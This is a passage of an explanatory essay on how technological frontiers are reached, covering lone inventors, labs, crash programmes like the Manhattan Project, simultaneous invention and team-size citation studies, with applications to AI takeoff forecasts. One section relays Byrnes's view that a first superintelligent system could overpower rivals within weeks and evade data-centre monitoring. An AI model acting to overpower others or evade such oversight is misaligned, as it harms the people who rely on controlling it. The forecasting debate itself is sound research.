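# How technological frontiers are reached: lone inventors, industrial laboratories, state programmes and races, and what they tell us about AI

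## What a capability frontier is and who has reached one

A capability frontier is the best performance anyone has achieved at a technical task by a given time. Examples are the highest speed any aircraft had reached by 1950 and the lowest error rate of any speech recogniser today. Historians and economists have long argued over whether single inventors, company laboratories or governments under time pressure move these frontiers. People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) have joined the argument more recently because they want to know who will build systems far more powerful than today's and how far behind everyone else will be. Some of the disagreement is real, but much of it arises because people measure different things, or date different events, and call them all "the breakthrough".

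Whether a technology arrived suddenly depends on the unit of measurement, as the atomic bomb shows. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), the philosopher Toby Ord writes that plutonium is about three million times as explosive as TNT by weight, and two million times as explosive as the best earlier material. Yet he estimates that each additional plutonium bomb probably still cost more than the equivalent amount of TNT, even excluding development costs. He allows that the comparison may change once delivery is included, since a single bomber was enough. By these estimates, the frontier jumped in 1945 in explosive power per kilogram but not per dollar.

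The word "anyone" in the definition includes people who keep their results secret. A secret result moves the frontier on the day it happens, even if outsiders don't learn of it for years.

### Idea, demonstration, product, adoption

Accounts of an invention often conflate four events. The first is the idea of how the thing could work, which someone may have without any means of building it. The second is a demonstration that it works at all, however clumsily. The third is a usable product, which does the job people wanted it for. The fourth is wide adoption, when many others have the product and use it. Only the demonstration and the product can move a frontier, because an idea doesn't change the best performance achieved and adoption spreads a performance that somebody has already achieved.

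For nuclear fission, these events were years apart. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 (UC San Diego, *Szilard and the Idea of a new bomb*). In a chain reaction, each nuclear event releases particles that set off further events. The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus by a neutron, in December 1938. According to the US National Park Service, the first reactor, CP-1, sustained a chain reaction on 2 December 1942, and the first bomb test followed on 16 July 1945.

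The idea dates from 1933. The reactor was its first demonstration, and the bomb was the product that the government funding the work wanted. Hahn's discovery fits the scheme awkwardly, because he found a fact about nature rather than building a device. But Szilard's idea was of little practical use without that discovery. Szilard had begun experiments to find a substance that would sustain a chain reaction, and, as Ord notes, the search was very hard because he did not know that fission existed. For a weapon, adoption means that other states acquire it, from the Soviet Union in 1949 to China in 1964.

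The atomic bomb took about twelve years from the idea, six and a half from the discovery of fission, and a little over two and a half from the reactor. Someone who credits the physicist who had the idea and someone who credits the wartime organisation that built the bomb may each be right, but about different dates. Histories of invention that start with one person's flash of insight make individuals look more important, because having an idea takes fewer resources than any of the other three steps.

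### Inventors, laboratories and states

The lone-inventor model is the view that breakthroughs come mainly from one person or a very small group with few resources, and would not otherwise have come soon. The last condition matters most, because if someone else would have made the same discovery a month later, the inventor deserves credit for being first, but the world would have been much the same without him. The natural evidence against the model is therefore simultaneous invention, in which two or more parties independently make the same invention or discovery at about the same time. For example, the Soviet physicist Lev Landau independently reached Szilard's idea in 1934.

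An industrial laboratory is a permanent research organisation that a company owns and pays for. The standard example is Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T. Unlike a team assembled for one job, such a laboratory keeps its staff, instruments and know-how when a project ends, and the next project builds on them. The drawback is that the company chooses the problems and has reasons to prefer those that suit its business. Two physicists, John Bardeen and Walter Brattain, built the first working transistor at Bell in December 1947, which counts as a success for both a small group and a large organisation.

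A crash programme is a state-backed effort to reach one specified technical goal by a deadline, with cost treated as secondary. The standard example is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010) presents it as the organisational model for the "big science" that the United States pursued after the war. The project's managers relied on two practices that recur in other programmes. The first was parallel approaches, which means pursuing several technical solutions to one problem at the same time. The second was overlapping stages, which means starting a later stage, such as building a factory, before the earlier research is finished. For example, according to the National Park Service chronology, the project's head, General Leslie Groves, approved the site for large-scale plutonium production in January 1943,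 ten months before the first full-scale reactor ran.

Governments also fund research through research portfolios, which are sets of many separately managed projects with one funder and no single end product. A medical research agency that supports thousands of unrelated grants has a portfolio. If one grant fails, the others can continue, whereas a failure at an essential step of a crash programme delays everything that depends on it. This is one reason crash programmes pay for backup methods.

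In all these arrangements, Ord distinguishes between two kinds of step towards a technology. Some need "insight", by which he means the capacity of very talented individuals to produce sudden progress. Others need "grind", steady progress that a sponsor can buy with money and less skilled labour. The atomic bomb needed both, although scientific work took only 8 per cent of a total budget of about $1.8 billion. Scientists were cheap to hire, but no country could quickly find many more of the best ones. Spending is therefore a poor guide to which steps were hard, though a better guide to which steps an outsider could have seen.

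In a technology race, two or more parties pursue the same capability, and each changes its effort because of what it believes about the others. Two laboratories that work on the same problem without knowing about each other are not racing, however close together they finish. Because the definition depends on belief, a party can speed up out of fear of a rival that has in fact slowed down or given up. All five major powers of the Second World War attempted an atomic bomb, but the United States and Britain soon became partners. They feared Germany as a rival, and neither had much reason to watch Japan's effort.

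The lead is the time between the first and second parties reaching a capability. For the atomic bomb it was about four years, from the American test of 1945 to the Soviet one of 1949. A lead, like the frontier itself, depends on which event we date. If we date the idea instead of the test, Szilard was ahead of Landau by about a year, though neither man was close to having a weapon.

### Two pictures of the next frontier

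Forecasters of AI tend to reason from one of two pictures of how a new frontier is reached. The dispute took its best-known form in 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a long series of blog posts over whether AI systems would improve their own abilities very quickly. Many others have since joined the dispute, and they draw their evidence mainly from the history of technology.

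A small group could pull far ahead by surprise if an undiscovered insight separates existing systems from far more capable ones and takes little money to exploit. In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI-safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) guesses that zero to thirty person-years of research will separate a method that looks irrelevant from superintelligence. He defines superintelligence as AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He thinks the transition will take at most two years, and that one consumer gaming chip could train a system of human ability. These guesses rest on his reading of what the human brain computes, and they concern a brain-like kind of AI that nobody has yet built. He does not expect any of this from large language models, the systems trained on huge amounts of text that today's leading companies sell.

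In the other picture, large organisations advance by visible spending, with rivals close behind. The main argument for expecting gradual progress, given in Paul Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018), is that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. If that version is already valuable, it will attract money and imitators before the better one exists. From this view Christiano made a measurable forecast that world output, which now doubles about every 25 years, will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) sets out the forecast and reports that Christiano still gave the sudden alternative about one chance in three.

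Much of the disagreement is about cost, which in AI is usually measured by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer uses to train a model. More operations require more chips, electricity and money, so the training compute of the best models indicates how large an organisation must be to match them.

The two pictures lead to different expectations about matters that a historian can look up in past cases.

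| | Small group, by surprise | Large organisations, in view |
|---|---|---|
| Warning time | Two years at most, possibly none | Years, during which weaker versions are already in use |
| Contenders | Many obscure groups, with no telling which one matters | A limited number, most of them known |
| Lead | Long while the method stays secret, or short but decisive | Short, because rivals are doing nearly the same work |

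The entry for the small group's lead needs explaining. The lead could be short even if nobody else would have had the group's insight for years, because others could copy a cheap method once they knew it. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of actors could then train such a system. This does not reassure him, because he thinks the first system could overpower its competitors before they caught up, perhaps with a lead of only weeks. There is some historical evidence about how long leads last in months and years, but much less about whether a lead of a few weeks could be decisive.

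Accounts also differ on how many contenders the other picture involves. Byrnes says its adherents imagine about five giant firms, while the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) describes AI development as spread across tens of firms and countries, and treats this as a major difference from nuclear weapons. Both can be true if tens of organisations work on AI but only a few can afford to work at the frontier.

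The atomic bomb itself fits neither picture well. Yudkowsky cites it as a sudden arrival because no slightly worse atomic bomb came before it, and he is right about explosive power per kilogram. But a government built it through an industrial effort larger than any before, which counts against the first picture. The effort was also secret, and no one else matched it for four years, which counts against the second. Each picture combines separate claims about the winner's size, the visibility of its work and the closeness of its rivals, and a historical case can support one of these claims while refuting another.

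AI forecasters care how much warning people will get because it affects which preparations make sense. Alexander explains that with years of warning, people could test systems slightly below human ability and involve governments, though no single party would control the result. With no warning, every safety measure would have to be ready beforehand, but the leading group could act without persuading anyone else. Governments that want to supervise AI by monitoring large data centres are assuming that advanced AI will need them. Byrnes argues that if a gaming chip is enough, this monitoring helps only a little.

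The two sides agree that safety work should be done early. Ord estimates that even a project as well guarded as the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos would leak its key ideas within two months to two years. The leader would then have almost no spare time for safety work, so that work has to proceed alongside the main research. Byrnes's reason for starting early is that he expects no warning.

A forecaster who starts from history has to pick a reference class, the set of past cases from which to take a base rate, and that choice can determine the forecast. Alexander mocks the practice with a debater who argues that AI will be slow because a computer's case resembles a shell, and turtles are slow. The more serious examples on his list also conflict, since the Industrial Revolution took decades but the atomic bomb destroyed a city on its first use in war. Base rates still have some influence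 on people who dislike what they imply. Byrnes concedes that where large profits are at stake, sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier are rare. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction.

Selection bias is harder to see. It arises when cases are chosen because they succeeded or became famous. It is common in biographies of inventors, since few people write about someone whose machine did not work. Ord admits that his own list of people who changed the course of the bomb's development leans towards those whose actions turned out to have large effects. But the failed wartime attempts to build a bomb left records too, which is unusual. Five major powers tried, and by August 1945 only the American programme, with British help, had a weapon.

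## The lone inventor and the record of simultaneous invention

The lone-inventor model combines three claims: very few people did the work, they had few resources, and nobody else would soon have done it. People who argue about famous inventors tend to defend one claim and assume they have defended all three. The Wright brothers, for example, were two men who paid for their experiments out of their bicycle business. This supports the first two claims, but someone else might soon have built an aeroplane without them. The third claim is the hardest to test because it concerns something that never happened. Historians have mostly tested it by looking for other people who independently invented the same thing at about the same time.

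### Lists of discoveries made more than once

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both developed calculus, Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both invented a telephone. Ogburn and Thomas argued, roughly, that many inventions are inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist. When people had boats and steam engines, for example, somebody was going to build a steamboat. This idea was firmly established in sociology by the time Robert Merton reviewed the subject in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963).

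The list is weaker evidence about technology than its length suggests. Ogburn and Thomas took their cases from histories of science and generally followed the historians in deciding what counted as the same discovery. They left out the circulation of the blood because the two claimants had made such different contributions, but they kept the theory that the solar system formed from a cloud of gas, although Pierre-Simon Laplace had worked it out in more scientific detail than Immanuel Kant. They also set no limit on the time between discoveries. The list includes Gregor Mendel's results on heredity, which others rediscovered 35 years later, and a principle of hydrostatics that Archimedes and Simon Stevin found about eighteen centuries apart. The entry for the incandescent lamp gives two claims, from 1838 and 1846, neither of them Thomas Edison's. Only 13 of the 148 entries are in the final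 group, mechanical inventions. Some electrical devices and scientific instruments appear elsewhere, but most of the list is mathematics and facts about nature.

A bigger problem is that Ogburn and Thomas collected only the cases with more than one discoverer, so nobody can work out from their list what share of all inventions had several makers. They had a reasonable excuse for leaving the others out. Once an invention is widely known, nobody has any reason to invent it again, so the lack of a second inventor is weak evidence for either side.

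Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber later studied 264 cases of independent discovery, which Merton called "multiples" however many years separated the discoveries. Of these, 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three. About a fifth of the multiples fell within a single year, while about a third spanned ten years or more. If the question is whether a rival would soon have made the same discovery, a ten-year gap is more evidence for the lone inventor's importance than against it.

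Discoveries that their first makers never announced are better evidence, because the later discoverers could not have copied them. The English scientist Henry Cavendish left many results unpublished, and others made the same discoveries after his death. As *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts, Merton argued in 1961 that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", so discoveries made only once need a special explanation. Cavendish's case is good evidence that someone will eventually repeat a discovery, but not that they will do so quickly, because he had found what is now called Ohm's law by 1781 and Georg Ohm published it in 1827.

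Merton wrote in his 1963 paper that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that nobody has properly identified, since historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many others tried and failed. If funders had backed only one or two of those people, the discovery might not have come for a long time. He also argued that geniuses mattered even though others would eventually have made their discoveries, because it would have taken a considerable number of lesser scientists to make them all. If he is right, losing a genius would delay progress on many problems at once.

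### Lemley and his critics

*The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2011), by Mark Lemley, extends this argument from ordinary discoveries to the great inventions. Lemley, a patent lawyer and Stanford professor, examined 33 inventions by his own count, many of them standard examples of individual genius. He classed an invention as pioneering if it created a new market, opened new opportunities in several existing ones or made current technology obsolete. He concluded that nearly all the inventions he examined came from simultaneous invention, gradual improvement by many people, or both.

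Lemley's best cases are strong. Bell and Gray filed papers for a telephone at the patent office on the same day in 1876, before Bell had a working one. Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce, at different companies, invented the integrated circuit, which puts many electronic components on one piece of silicon, within a few months of each other. Noyce said that if his firm hadn't done it, someone else would have very soon. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany developed jet engines at roughly the same time. Other cases are weaker. The rival claimants to the laser had worked together at Columbia University, and Lemley concedes that they did not invent it truly independently.

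His conclusion is also easier to satisfy than it first appears, because gradual improvement differs from simultaneous invention. Every inventor builds on earlier work, which is evidence that no one person did everything, but it doesn't show that a second person was about to take the same final step.

In *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (IPWatchdog, 2011), John Howells and Ron Katznelson disputed Lemley's accounts of the light bulb and the aeroplane. Lemley had written that William Sawyer and Albon Man invented the incandescent bulb and that Edison merely found a better filament. Howells and Katznelson replied that the courts had found the Sawyer and Man patent invalid, and that their lamps burned for only a few hours. Edison's design led to a lamp that lasted about a hundred times longer, which made electric lighting economic after three decades of other people's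 experiments. They also objected to Lemley's description of a race between the Wrights and Glenn Curtiss. The Wrights applied for their patent in March 1903, while Curtiss first tried to enter the field in May 1906, by offering to sell them engines.

In *Lemley Responds*, Lemley answered that his critics had examined only four of the 33 inventions and had not addressed the telegraph, the telephone or the computer. He also said they had ignored the English inventor Joseph Swan when discussing the lamp. Writing again for IPWatchdog, Howells and Katznelson pointed out that Lemley was now defending "sequential improvement", which isn't the same as simultaneous invention. They also claimed to have found serious errors in all four cases they checked, and asked why anyone should trust the other 29.

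Lemley is right about the electric lamp, and his critics are right about the Wrights. Edison's lamp was far better than Sawyer and Man's, so he did advance the frontier on the measure that mattered to customers. But Swan demonstrated a carbon lamp in the north of England within a year of Edison's success in 1879, and Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* also lists a Russian claimant, Alexander Lodygin. Without Edison, electric light would probably have come only a little later. The Wrights' case is different because Curtiss was not a competitor when they first flew. The critics' statistical argument about the other 29 cases is weak, because they chose which four to check rather than drawing them at random. It is still a reason to rely more on Lemley's well-documented cases than on his total.

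Both sides also cite patent statistics, which seem to conflict but can both be true because they measure different things. Howells and Katznelson cite the rarity of "interferences", the patent office's term for disputes between independent applicants who claim the same invention. Lemley cites evidence that between 90 and 98 per cent of modern patent lawsuits are against people who developed their products independently. An interference requires two people to claim the same thing while priority is still undecided, so counting interferences misses inventors who gave up on hearing that a rival had won. A lawsuit requires only that a later product fall within the wording of an earlier patent, so Lemley's figure includes people who arrived years afterwards and people whose inventions were only loosely similar.

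Lemley accepts that there are exceptions and notes that many of them were accidents. Alexander Fleming found penicillin because mould contaminated a bacterial sample, and Charles Goodyear discovered how to vulcanise rubber when a batch ended up on a stove. This is what one would expect if second inventors usually appear because many people are working towards the same goal, since people cannot deliberately work towards an accident.

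### How many multiples chance would produce

An invention with only one maker isn't necessarily the work of genius, because chance alone could give some inventions several makers and others only one. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price illustrated this in 1963 with a thousand blindfolded people who each reach at random for one of a thousand apples on a tree. Several people will reach for some apples, one person for others, and nobody for the rest, even though no apple is special and nobody is a better picker.

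The number of hands on each apple very nearly follows a Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent, individually unlikely events occur. If inventions have an average of *m* independent makers, the probability that a given invention has exactly *k* makers is

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

When *m* is 1, the probability that an invention has no maker is e^(−1), or 36.8 per cent, and the probability that it has exactly one is the same. That leaves 26.4 per cent with two or more. Nobody hears about the inventions that were never made, so the 26.4 per cent should be divided by the 63.2 per cent that were. About 42 per cent of the inventions that people make are therefore made more than once, and the other 58 per cent have a single maker purely by luck.

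A thousand possible inventions happen to produce 264 multiples under these assumptions, the same number that Merton and Barber studied, so we can compare the two sets directly.

| Independent makers | Expected among 1,000 possible inventions | Merton and Barber's cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | not observable |
| One | 368 | not counted |
| Two | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 61 | 51 |
| Four | 15 | 17 |
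| Five or more | 4 | 17 |

The simple model fits closely up to four makers and poorly beyond that, probably because it gives every invention the same average, when some problems attract far more people than others.

The odds are different for an individual inventor. Only 368 of the thousand people who reached for apples got one to themselves, so each person had a 63 per cent chance of reaching for the same apple as someone else. This may partly explain why so many inventors end up in fights over who was first.

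The chance model undermines arguments for genius, but it does not support the idea that inventions are inevitable. If possible inventions have an average of one maker each, more than a third are never made. For an invention to have a 95 per cent chance of being made, the average must be about three, and then 84 per cent of the inventions made would have more than one maker. Lemley's survey suggests that the most valuable inventions are at the high end of this range, which is plausible because valuable goals attract more people.

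We can't tell from the record of multiples how many inventions are that safe. The psychologist Dean Simonton simulated six versions of the chance model, adding complications such as researchers learning of each other's successes and failures. All six produced the same distribution of multiples but different numbers of possible discoveries that nobody makes. We would need that number to say how often a breakthrough depended on a particular person.

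### The chain reaction before and after fission

The average number of makers can also change suddenly, and the idea of a nuclear chain reaction is an unusually clear example. Ord counts only two people, Szilard and Landau, who had the idea in the six years before the news of fission became public in January 1939. Then Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all reached it independently within about a week. The rate rose several hundredfold, although the numbers are tiny.

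This is a clear example of simultaneous invention because the three newcomers are unlikely to have copied the idea. Szilard had kept his idea secret, and Landau had not published his. The newcomers had an experimental fact that made the idea much easier to see. Szilard guessed that this would happen and meant to ask Fermi and Joliot-Curie to keep quiet, but a bad cold delayed him.

Szilard in 1933 nearly fits the lone-inventor model, if we consider only the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. He needed almost no resources, and only one other person is known to have thought of it in the next five years. By the end of January 1939 he was entirely replaceable. Whether an idea depends on a particular person can therefore change from one year to another with what everyone else has just learned.

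Fission itself was the harder discovery. Fermi's team had been splitting uranium nuclei since 1934 without realising it, and the world's physicists and chemists took four years to understand what was happening. The German chemist Ida Noddack had suggested the right answer in 1934, but Ord notes that she offered no proof and had little influence. Merton argues that repeated discoveries are not wasted effort, partly because scientists often overlook the first announcement, and a second or third makes it more likely that somebody will act on it.

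### Small groups against large organisations

The other two claims, about few people and few resources, are easier to test because we can see who did the work and who paid. The Wright brothers are the strongest example in favour of both. They estimated that they had spent less than $1,000, while the War Department gave their rival Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, $50,000 to build an aircraft that could carry a man. Langley's machine crashed into the Potomac River in October 1903 and again that December, nine days before the Wrights flew at Kitty Hawk.

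Extra money doesn't help much when the sponsor has paid for the wrong part of the problem, as Langley's failure shows. His engine produced more than four times as much power as the Wrights' engine, so poor engineering doesn't explain the failure. But he had enlarged an unmanned model that flew well in 1896, and he put a man aboard who had no experience of flying. The Wrights thought control was the unsolved problem, and they spent years on gliders learning to balance and turn.

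Even so, the Wrights built on earlier work. Lemley recounts that they wrote to the Smithsonian in 1899 for everything it had on flight, and so learned of George Cayley's basic layout of wings and tail and Otto Lilienthal's gliding. They also consulted Octave Chanute, an experienced engineer. Their own contribution was to control the aircraft by twisting the wings and moving the rudder at the same time. Ogburn and Thomas counted the flying machine as a multiple, with Langley as one of the claimants, but he never got a person into the air. Alberto Santos-Dumont made a short powered flight near Paris in 1906, which suggests that without the Wrights the world might have waited only a few more years. French builders had already heard about the Wrights' gliders by then, so the wait could have been longer.

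Rocketry began in a similar way but developed differently. The American physicist Robert Goddard launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket in 1926 with a few helpers and modest grants. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky in Russia and Hermann Oberth in Germany had each worked out the theory of rocket flight into space, and Johannes Winkler flew a liquid-fuelled rocket in Germany in 1931. Goddard kept improving his rockets with a small crew for another decade, but none of them reached an altitude of three kilometres.

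Peenemünde, the rocket centre that the German military opened on the Baltic coast in 1937, employed thousands of people. In October 1942 it launched an A-4, the missile later known as the V-2, to a height of about 85 kilometres. Goddard had shown sixteen years earlier that a liquid-fuelled rocket could fly. The remaining task was to make large engines, pumps and guidance systems work together, which involved too many jobs for a small crew to attempt at once. Goddard lost his lead once progress depended on a large organisation.

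Lemley's one clear case of a lone inventor is Chester Carlson, a patent attorney who invented the photocopying process later called xerography. Carlson made his first copy in a rented room in New York in 1938. He had read widely beforehand and said he was inspired by the physicist Paul Selenyi, who had recorded images with electric charge. Large companies were also working on copying, but they were pursuing the chemistry of photographic film. Lemley found no evidence that anyone else was close to Carlson's method.

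This is good evidence for the third claim, but only for a limited period, because Carlson's process became public within about ten years and after that nobody needed to invent it independently. Carlson also spent years offering the process to companies, and more than twenty turned him down. Their rejections are better evidence that the invention would have come later without him, since companies that didn't want it were probably not about to develop it themselves.

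Carlson could not have turned xerography into a usable product alone. In 1944 the Battelle Memorial Institute, a non-profit research organisation in Ohio, agreed to develop the process, and its researchers found that selenium worked far better than the sulphur he had used on his plates. Haloid, a small maker of photographic paper, then took a licence and spent more than a decade on the engineering. Its first really successful office copier went on sale in 1959, and the company became Xerox. The lone-inventor model therefore fits the idea and first demonstration of xerography, but not the development that led to a usable product 21 years later.

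John Jewkes, David Sawers and Richard Stillerman made the best-known attempt to count such cases in *The Sources of Invention* (1958). They examined 61 important inventions, mostly from the twentieth century, and classed more than half as the work of individuals. They defined individuals broadly, including people who did much of the pioneering work on their own account with limited help, and university staff free to follow their own ideas. Their classification was based on who did the early work, and counting the organisations needed to bring each invention into use would have given individuals a smaller share. They also chose which inventions to include, a weakness that statistical studies of team size in patents and papers avoid.

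Their count does not show whether anyone else would soon have made the same inventions. They class the jet engine as an individual invention because Whittle began it with very little support, while Lemley classes it as simultaneous because von Ohain was building another in Germany. The jet engine therefore supports the case for individuals on the first two claims but counts against the lone-inventor model on the third.

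## Individuals and teams in patents and papers

Statistical studies cover every paper or patent in a large database, rather than a hand-picked list like Jewkes's. Nobody can read millions of documents and decide which were breakthroughs, so researchers need a measure that a computer can calculate. Nearly all use citations, the references that later papers and patents make to earlier ones.

The simplest measure is the number of citations a work receives, and researchers often call anything in the top 5 per cent a hit. A high count shows that many people found a work useful, but not whether it started a new field or improved a standard method. Patent citations are even harder to interpret because they have legal consequences. Citing earlier work can narrow what a patent covers, so applicants have a reason to omit citations, and patent examiners add many of their own.

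### Teams and citation counts

Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi made the best-known comparison of teams and individuals in 2007, using 19.9 million research articles and 2.1 million American patents. They counted any paper or patent with more than one named author or inventor as the work of a team. In science and engineering, the average paper had 1.9 authors at the start of their data and 3.5 authors 45 years later. Expensive equipment can't fully explain this growth, because teams also spread in subjects that need little of it, such as mathematics, where their share of papers rose from 19 to 57 per cent.

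Team papers in science and engineering received 1.7 times as many citations as solo papers in 1955 and 2.1 times as many in 2000. Removing self-citations, which teams have more authors to make, reduced the advantage by only 5 to 10 per cent. The change was larger among the most cited papers. In the 1950s, solo scientists were more likely than teams to write papers that nobody cited, but also more likely to write the most cited ones. By 2000, a team paper was 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to reach 1,000 citations. In patents, individuals were no more likely than teams to produce the most cited work even in 1975, when the data begin.

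These figures are evidence against the idea of the solitary genius, but weaker evidence against the lone-inventor model, which also allows for very small groups. Two people count as a team here, so the Wright brothers would be in the same category as a national laboratory. The average patent still had only 2.3 inventors at the end of the period. The number of names is also a poor measure of resources, since one inventor named on a patent may have had help from a company laboratory.

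Singh and Fleming (2010), in *Lone Inventors as Sources of Breakthroughs*, studied more than half a million patents and found that lone inventors, especially those who belonged to no organisation, produced fewer breakthroughs and more very poor inventions than teams did. A higher average for teams would not by itself show this, because individuals could still produce the best work if their results varied more. Singh and Fleming had expected collaboration to lead to both more breakthroughs and fewer very poor inventions, because colleagues reject bad ideas early and bring more knowledge to combine into good ones.

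Chan, Mihm and Sosa (2021), in *Revisiting the Role of Collaboration in Creating Breakthrough Inventions*, replied that the advantage of teams over lone inventors depends on whether an invention can be split into parts. If it can't, a team has less to gain from dividing the work. They found that, for such inventions, people who had collaborated in the past but now worked alone could do better than teams.

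Inventors choose their partners, so none of these comparisons is an experiment. Someone with a promising idea can more easily attract colleagues and money, so a good idea may lead to a team rather than the other way round. Some projects also need a large team from the start, whatever their quality.

### The burden of knowledge

*The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (Jones, 2008) proposes that teams have grown because accumulating knowledge leaves inventors with more to learn before they can add to it. Inventors can study for longer, or learn a narrower subject and rely on colleagues for the rest. Jones's example is the microprocessor, a computer's central processor on a single chip. Ted Hoff had the idea and Stan Mazor helped him develop it, but of the three, only Federico Faggin knew how to turn the design into a working chip.

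Jones looked for both responses in American patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and it increased in all 36 technical categories he used. Inventors' age at their first patent rose by about 0.66 years per decade. Solo inventors also became less likely to change technical field between patents, which suggests that they were specialising. The evidence on age is the weakest of the three, because Jones found birth dates for only about 56,000 inventors through a public website, and they were not a random sample.

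Jones also compared fields, estimating how much knowledge lay behind each patent by counting the patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. Fields with more accumulated knowledge had larger teams and more specialised inventors, but people made their first invention at about the same age in every field. He argues that people would avoid a field that required many more years of study for the same income, so inventors in demanding fields narrow their expertise instead of training for longer.

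Teams could also have grown because cheaper communication makes it easier to work together, or because customs about who deserves to be named as an author have changed. Jones further argues that the burden helps explain why economic productivity did not grow faster even as countries employed many more researchers, but this is harder to establish. *Against the burden of knowledge*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that ideas may also have become harder to turn into products, or that badly designed scientific institutions may waste the extra researchers.

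If Jones is right, lone inventors should do best in young fields, where there is less to learn. This fits the early history of flight, when the Wright brothers, who made bicycles, could still master everything the Smithsonian sent them.

### Small teams and the disruption index

Citation counts do not distinguish work that replaces earlier ideas from work that builds on them. Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith devised the disruption index in 2017 to make that distinction. If later authors cite a new paper but ignore the older papers it drew on, the new one has apparently displaced them. If later authors cite the old and the new together, it has apparently added to them. The formula is

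D = (N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R)

Here N_F is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references. N_B is the number that cite the new paper and at least one of its references, and N_R is the number that cite at least one of the references but not the new paper. If six later papers cite only the new paper, two cite both, and two cite only the references, then D is (6 − 2) / 10, or 0.4. The index runs from −1, for work that only develops earlier ideas, to +1, for work that completely displaces them.

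The index does not measure importance. A paper gets the maximum score if one person cites it and nobody cites its references again.

Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans applied the index in a 2017 draft and then in a 2019 *Nature* paper, *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*. The published study covers more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. In all three groups, disruption fell as team size increased. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a hit paper, but 72 per cent more likely to write one of the most disruptive 5 per cent of papers. Both chances are small. For example, if 4 per cent of five-author papers were that disruptive, about 7 per cent of solo papers would be.

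Wu and colleagues also found that small teams drew on older and less popular work, and that their papers took longer to attract attention. To check whether the effect arose because different people choose different team sizes, they compared each scientist's papers with one another, allowing for subject matter. Nearly two thirds of the effect remained. This rules out many explanations, but the same scientist may still save a risky idea for a solo paper and take a routine one to a large collaboration. Small size also seems not to be enough by itself, since among papers that acknowledged money from major government funders, small teams were no more disruptive than large ones.

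### Is the small-team advantage real?

The most serious objections concern the index itself. If a database lists no references for a paper, N_B and N_R are both zero, so a single citation gives the paper the maximum score. Holst and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, attribute an apparent decline in disruptive research to such errors. The same errors could inflate the scores of single-author papers, because these tend to have the shortest reference lists.

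Long reference lists cause the opposite problem. Suppose the paper in the worked example had cited one additional work, a well-known one. Ten later papers cite that work but not the new paper, which raises N_R from 2 to 12 and halves the score to 0.2. If two of the six papers that had cited only the new paper also cite the well-known work, they move from N_F to N_B, and the score falls to zero even though the new paper's findings haven't changed.

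In *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*, Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2023) point out that reference lists have been growing for decades, which pushes the index towards zero. Teams have grown over the same decades, so a fall in the index could be mistaken for an effect of team size. In *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, Lin, Li and Wu (2025) reply that larger teams still score lower after allowing for reference length, citations and date. They also warn that counting only the first five years of citations can make large teams look more disruptive, because small teams may wait a decade or more for recognition.

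In October 2026 two preprints, papers released before peer review, reached opposite conclusions. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, analysed 47 million publications with at least five references each. They reproduced the small-team advantage, then randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until their lists were as short as those of single authors. The standard index then rose with team size. But this test may overcorrect. An author who cites only ten papers will probably include the closest predecessor, while random deletion can remove it and make the new paper look more original than it was. Huang and Xie acknowledge that deletion changes which predecessors remain, and do not claim to have measured a causal effect.

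They also proposed a new measure, 1D, which applies the same formula to one reference at a time and averages the results, so a paper with a long reference list is not automatically penalised. Average 1D rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. To check the measure, they took six collections of celebrated papers, including Nobel Prize-winning work, and calculated how often a celebrated paper outscored an ordinary one. In every collection, it did so at least 94 per cent of the time using 1D, compared with 26 to 79 per cent using the standard index.

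Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, replied with an example from physics. In 1995 Wolfgang Ketterle's group used sodium to make a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter in which very cold atoms behave as one. Another group had just made the first condensate, using rubidium, but the sodium one was more than a hundred times larger. The sodium paper's scores against four of its references differ greatly.

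| Earlier work that Ketterle's group cited | Citations | Score against that work alone |
|---|---|---|
| First condensate, in rubidium | over 5,000 | −0.59 |
| Parallel work in lithium | over 2,000 | −0.04 |
| A magnetic trap for atoms | about 350 | +0.89 |
| An optical trap for atoms | about 150 | +0.96 |

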